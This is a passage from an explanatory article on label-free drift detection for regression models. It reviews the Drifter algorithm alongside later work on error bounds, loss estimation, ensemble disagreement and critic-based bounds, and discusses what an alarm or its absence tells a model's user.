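Anyone can run the missing comparisons, because Puolamäki and colleagues have released the code for both the algorithm and the experiments. CRAN, the main package archive for the programming language R, also has a package called drifter, but it does not implement this algorithm. Biecek (2019), in *Package {drifter}*, released it some months before the Helsinki preprint. It compares the distributions of covariates in two datasets, and the errors and average response curves of two models.

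## What has later work added, and what does an alarm tell the user of a model?

In 2024, Puolamäki returned to the problem with Rafael Savvides and Hoang Phuc Hau Luu. They mainly wanted an upper limit on the expected squared error of any regression model at a single point x, where the true value is unknown. The distance measure that did well on the air quality data was only the baseline in their paper.

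### An error bound for a single point

Any such limit requires an assumption about how y behaves away from the training data. Savvides and colleagues assume that the true function comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The user only has to give upper limits for the function's variance, s², and for the covariance matrix C of its gradient, which describes how steeply the function tends to rise or fall in each direction. The user doesn't have to specify exactly how the correlation between two points depends on their positions. But the correlation must be smooth and depend only on the points' relative position, so the function is assumed to vary as much outside the training data as inside.

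The expected squared error of a model f at x is then

σ_y² + V(x) + B(x)²

Here σ_y² is the noise variance, and V(x) is the posterior variance, the uncertainty about the true function that remains given the training data. B(x) is the gap between f(x) and the Gaussian process's average prediction at x. Savvides and colleagues call this gap the bias, although it is defined for one trained model rather than averaged over many training sets. The user supplies the noise variance, and the theorems bound the other two terms.

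The bound on V(x) rests on the fact that a function with a limited gradient can't change arbitrarily fast. Let r be the distance between x and a training point, measured with C so that a step in a steep direction counts for more. The covariance between the function's values at the two points is at least s² · cos(r/s), and it follows that

V(x) ≤ [s⁴ · sin²(r/s) + σ_y² · s²] / (s² + σ_y²)

for r up to πs/2. Beyond that distance the bound is simply s², because the training point no longer provides any guaranteed information about x. More training points can only reduce the variance, so the nearest one gives a valid bound for the whole dataset.

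If s² is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1, the bound is 0.09 at a training point. It rises to 0.30 when x is 0.5 away from that point in a direction where the gradient has variance 1. In a direction where the function typically varies twice as fast, the gradient has variance 4, and the bound at the same distance is 0.73.

This helps with the saturating sensor, where linear models trained between 0 and 1 gave the same wrong prediction at x = 3. With s² and the gradient variance both equal to 1, x = 3 is far enough from the data for the bound on V(x) to reach its maximum, so the user gets a warning. As with the discrepancy, the warning would be the same if the predictions were right. The bound also assumes that one function produced both the old and the new data, which excludes real drift.

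### How useful the bound is in practice

The bound is loose. In simulations with 50 training points and two covariates, the bound on V(x) typically exceeded the true value by about four to six times that value. The bound on B(x) exceeded the true gap by 40 to 50 times in its general version and by 7 to 10 times in a tighter version. The tighter version is guaranteed only if the training points are so far apart that the function's values at them are nearly unrelated. Hourly air measurements are unlikely to meet this condition.

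Both versions depend on the length of the vector of all training values of y, which grows with the size of the dataset. The air quality data has 2,206 training points, so with y scaled to variance 1, this length is about 47. If the noise variance is 0.1, the tighter bound on B(x)² can reach about 7,300 far from the data. A user who compared this bound with the squared error threshold would get an alarm almost everywhere.

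A loose bound can still rank points correctly, and the drift test of Savvides and colleagues measured this ranking. They used 12 datasets, each with a random forest and an SVM. To create drift, they split each dataset along its most influential covariate, so the models had to predict for values of that covariate they hadn't seen in training. An error counted as large if it exceeded 80 percent of the errors on a separate validation set.

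The score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen point with a large error gets a higher indicator value than one with a small error. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The bound scored between 0.55 and 0.92 and beat the distance from the centre of the training data in 22 of 24 cases. In the other two, both on fuel consumption data, the difference was small. However, the bound scored below 0.70 in 11 cases, and a score that low is a weak basis for an alarm about a single prediction.

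Savvides and colleagues attribute the lowest scores to the difficulty of estimating C. They estimated it from the slopes of the regression model, so a covariate the model ignores gets no weight. This avoids the false alarms that irrelevant covariates can cause with a plain distance, but it fails if the model has learned the wrong slopes. They cite Drifter but do not compare the bound with it, although they use the same air quality data.

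### Local models as explanations

Puolamäki's group has also used simple models to explain an opaque one. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, start with hundreds of local explanations, such as linear models that each approximate the opaque model in a small neighbourhood. Many of these are nearly interchangeable, so a greedy algorithm picks a small subset, adding at each step the model that most improves the approximation. On many of their 12 datasets, five local models approximated the opaque one about as well as the full set of 500.

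They suggest that a new point could be considered an outlier if none of the selected models fits it, or if the best-fitting model differs from the one that fits similar points. This is similar to Drifter's idea, but applied to single points. Their main experiments measure how well the small set of models imitates the opaque model, but do not test whether it finds outliers.

Local explanations may also be less useful for warning of errors, because they usually learn from the opaque model's predictions and reproduce its mistakes. Drifter's segment models learn from true values instead, so their predictions can differ from the full model's where it has fitted the data badly. A point that no local explanation fits is one where the opaque model behaves unusually, but its prediction there may still be correct.

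### Estimating the error with a second model

Direct loss estimation gives the user a number to compare with σ. The developer applies the model to labelled data it was not trained on, records its error at each point, and trains a second model to predict these errors from the covariates and the first model's predictions. The second model's average output over a batch of new data estimates the first model's error on that batch.

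NannyML's *Estimating Performance for Regression*, a tutorial for an open-source monitoring library, demonstrates this on synthetic used-car prices. For five batches of 6,000 cars, the estimated RMSE stays close to 1,060. It then falls to about 930, and the library raises an alarm because its default thresholds are three standard deviations above and below the usual RMSE. Meanwhile, a second measure, which penalizes low predictions more heavily, rises from 0.27 to 0.31, so whether the model has improved depends on which errors matter to the user. The tutorial has no true values for the new batches, so it doesn't show whether the estimates were right.

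The second model is trained only on errors in the region covered by the labelled data. By default, NannyML uses a model built from decision trees, whose predictions level off outside that region. For a sensor calibrated in summer, the estimated error in deep winter would therefore be roughly the error on the coldest days in the labelled data. With linear segment models, Drifter's indicator would usually keep growing instead. Direct loss estimation works better when the new data contain more of the difficult cases the developer already knows about, and Drifter is safer when the new data are unlike any earlier data.

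*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) relies less on the accuracy of the error estimates, because it uses them only to separate points with large errors from the rest, with a cut-off calibrated on labelled data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate the average error of an opaque model in a new setting before anyone uses it there. Their method corrects for both the change of setting and past decisions that determined whose outcomes were recorded. On intensive care records, it tracked the true error better than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. Like other methods of this kind, it needs p(y | x) to be the same in both settings.

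### Drift detection for regression since 2021

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Drifter. In the closest follow-up, *A Conditioned Unsupervised Regression Framework* (2023), Richard and Belacel cite Oikarinen and colleagues as their inspiration and also retrain the model after an alarm, without new true values. They start with 120 labelled points, then use the linear model's own predictions in place of true values in a sliding window of training data. They regularly fit a new model to the window and adopt it if its predictions differ enough from the old model's.

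In seven of eight experiments, the retrained model had a lower error than one that was never updated, but often only slightly. For carbon monoxide in the air quality data, the RMSE fell from 1.46 to 1.41. The method seems unlikely to do much better, because if a window contains only the predictions of one linear model, OLS returns that same model, and retraining adds no information about y. In some experiments the threshold for an alarm was 10⁻¹⁶, which is about the size of a computer's rounding errors. Richard and Belacel also did not check whether the alarms coincided with large errors, so their results are little evidence for or against Drifter's central claim.

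Trat (2026), in *Robust Concept Drift Handling for Industrial Applications*, finds that only a few researchers have designed or tested drift detectors for regression, and that they used a small number of benchmark datasets. The review covers detectors with and without ground truth but does not mention Drifter. Many detectors still need true values, including the one in *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025).

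Label-free methods that ignore the model keep improving, but more sensitive methods also raise more alarms about harmless changes. In simulations with 100 covariates, one version of Tan and colleagues' detector found a shift of 0.04 standard deviations in the mean of every covariate in 99 of 100 runs. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, with independent covariates, such a shift would add less than 0.2 percent to the part of a linear model's squared error that comes from its estimated coefficients.

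### Disagreement far from the training data

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) provides more recent evidence on disagreement in ensembles, which are sets of models trained for the same task. The models were neural networks that differed only in their random starting points and predicted how an environment would respond to actions. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error was 0.68 in situations close to the training data, but only 0.03 in situations produced by random actions, where disagreement was useless for ranking errors.

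*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a simple example of how this happens. The networks learned a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin, then predicted its values at distances outside the training range. Their predictions all continued in nearly the same straight line, and the ratio of disagreement to error was only 0.09. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) considers a similar explanation for ensembles that were overconfident about arrangements of atoms very unlike the training data, and suggests adding a measure of distance. In the experiment with actions, combining disagreement with closeness to the training data ranked errors better than disagreement alone.

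These results are less damaging to Drifter than they may seem, because the networks in such ensembles usually share their training data and extrapolate in the same way, whereas Drifter's segment models learn from different periods. Linear segment models also make d behave partly like a distance when the full model's predictions level off. The results are more worrying when the full model extrapolates in straight lines, as linear models and many neural networks do.

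Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) deliberately look for disagreement by training a "critic", a second classifier that must agree with the one in use on the old data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The more the critic disagrees on the new data, the higher their bound on the error. For regression, a flexible critic could follow the saturating sensor's line up to x = 1 and then level off, which would show that the training data do not rule out an error of 2 at x = 3.

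*ODD* (2025) reports that other estimates often overstate a classifier's accuracy when the data change a lot. It tightens the critic's bound by discouraging disagreement where old and new data overlap. The bound still depends on finding the critic that disagrees most. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that training can miss this critic, in which case the bound may be lower than the true error.

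### What an alarm justifies

An alarm from Drifter means that the full model's predictions differ from those of nearly all the segment models by more than they usually did in training. The probability that an alarm is correct depends partly on how often the model fails. On the air quality data, where about a third of all batches failed, three alarms in four were correct. If Drifter flagged the same share of failing batches and the same share of other batches for a model that fails in one batch in a hundred, only about one alarm in twenty would be correct.

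An alarm is enough reason to check the inputs, which takes little effort. The check may quickly reveal a cause, such as a broken sensor, a change of units or a new kind of customer. If a wrong prediction would have serious consequences, the user can also stop relying on the model until the check is finished. The next step is to collect true values for the flagged batch, because only they can show whether the errors are large.

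An alarm alone does not justify retraining. Oda measured how much retraining helped after different kinds of drift, using 2,000 true values each time. After one type of real drift, retraining raised a classifier's accuracy from 60 to 86 percent. After virtual drift, accuracy rose only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent. The old classifier still worked well on the new inputs in that experiment, and Drifter is not supposed to raise an alarm in such cases. If true values confirm that a regression model is failing on unfamiliar inputs, retraining it with data from the new region makes sense.

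The kind of drift then determines what to do with the old training data. After virtual drift the data are still correct and worth keeping, but after real drift they can make the new model less accurate. Oda's monitor uses recent true values to distinguish the two, but it can do so only if the old and new covariates overlap. If they barely overlap, it reports that the two periods are not comparable and recommends collecting more data. None of Oda's test streams had so little overlap, so this recommendation is based on theory.

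### What silence leaves open

When Drifter raises no alarm, at least two segment models roughly agree with the full model on the new covariates. There may still be real drift, as in the bike rental data, or a mistake that all the models share. Even for the kind of drift that Drifter can detect, the absence of an alarm is only moderately reassuring. In the air quality data, 22 of the 159 batches without an alarm (14 percent) were failing, compared with 35 percent of all batches. A second label-free detector may catch some of these failures.

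A regular sample of true values can reveal any kind of failure, and the sample can be small. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and the user wants to know whether the RMSE has doubled. With ten randomly chosen true values, a standard test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect the doubling about 92 percent of the time. Ten daily counts would therefore probably have exposed the failing bike rental model. Data with occasional extreme errors, such as flight delays, need larger samples.

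Precision improves slowly after that. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that n true values from the new distribution can calibrate prediction intervals directly, with an error of order 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many values. The paper proposes using such values to choose between more elaborate corrections, but acknowledges that its guarantee does not show this to be better than direct calibration. Direct calibration also doesn't require p(y | x) to have stayed the same.

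The sample must include batches without an alarm. If users collect true values only after alarms, they learn how many alarms were false but not how many failures the detector missed. If they check 30 randomly chosen batches without an alarm and find no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in ten such batches is failing. The same values can help adjust Drifter's detection threshold.
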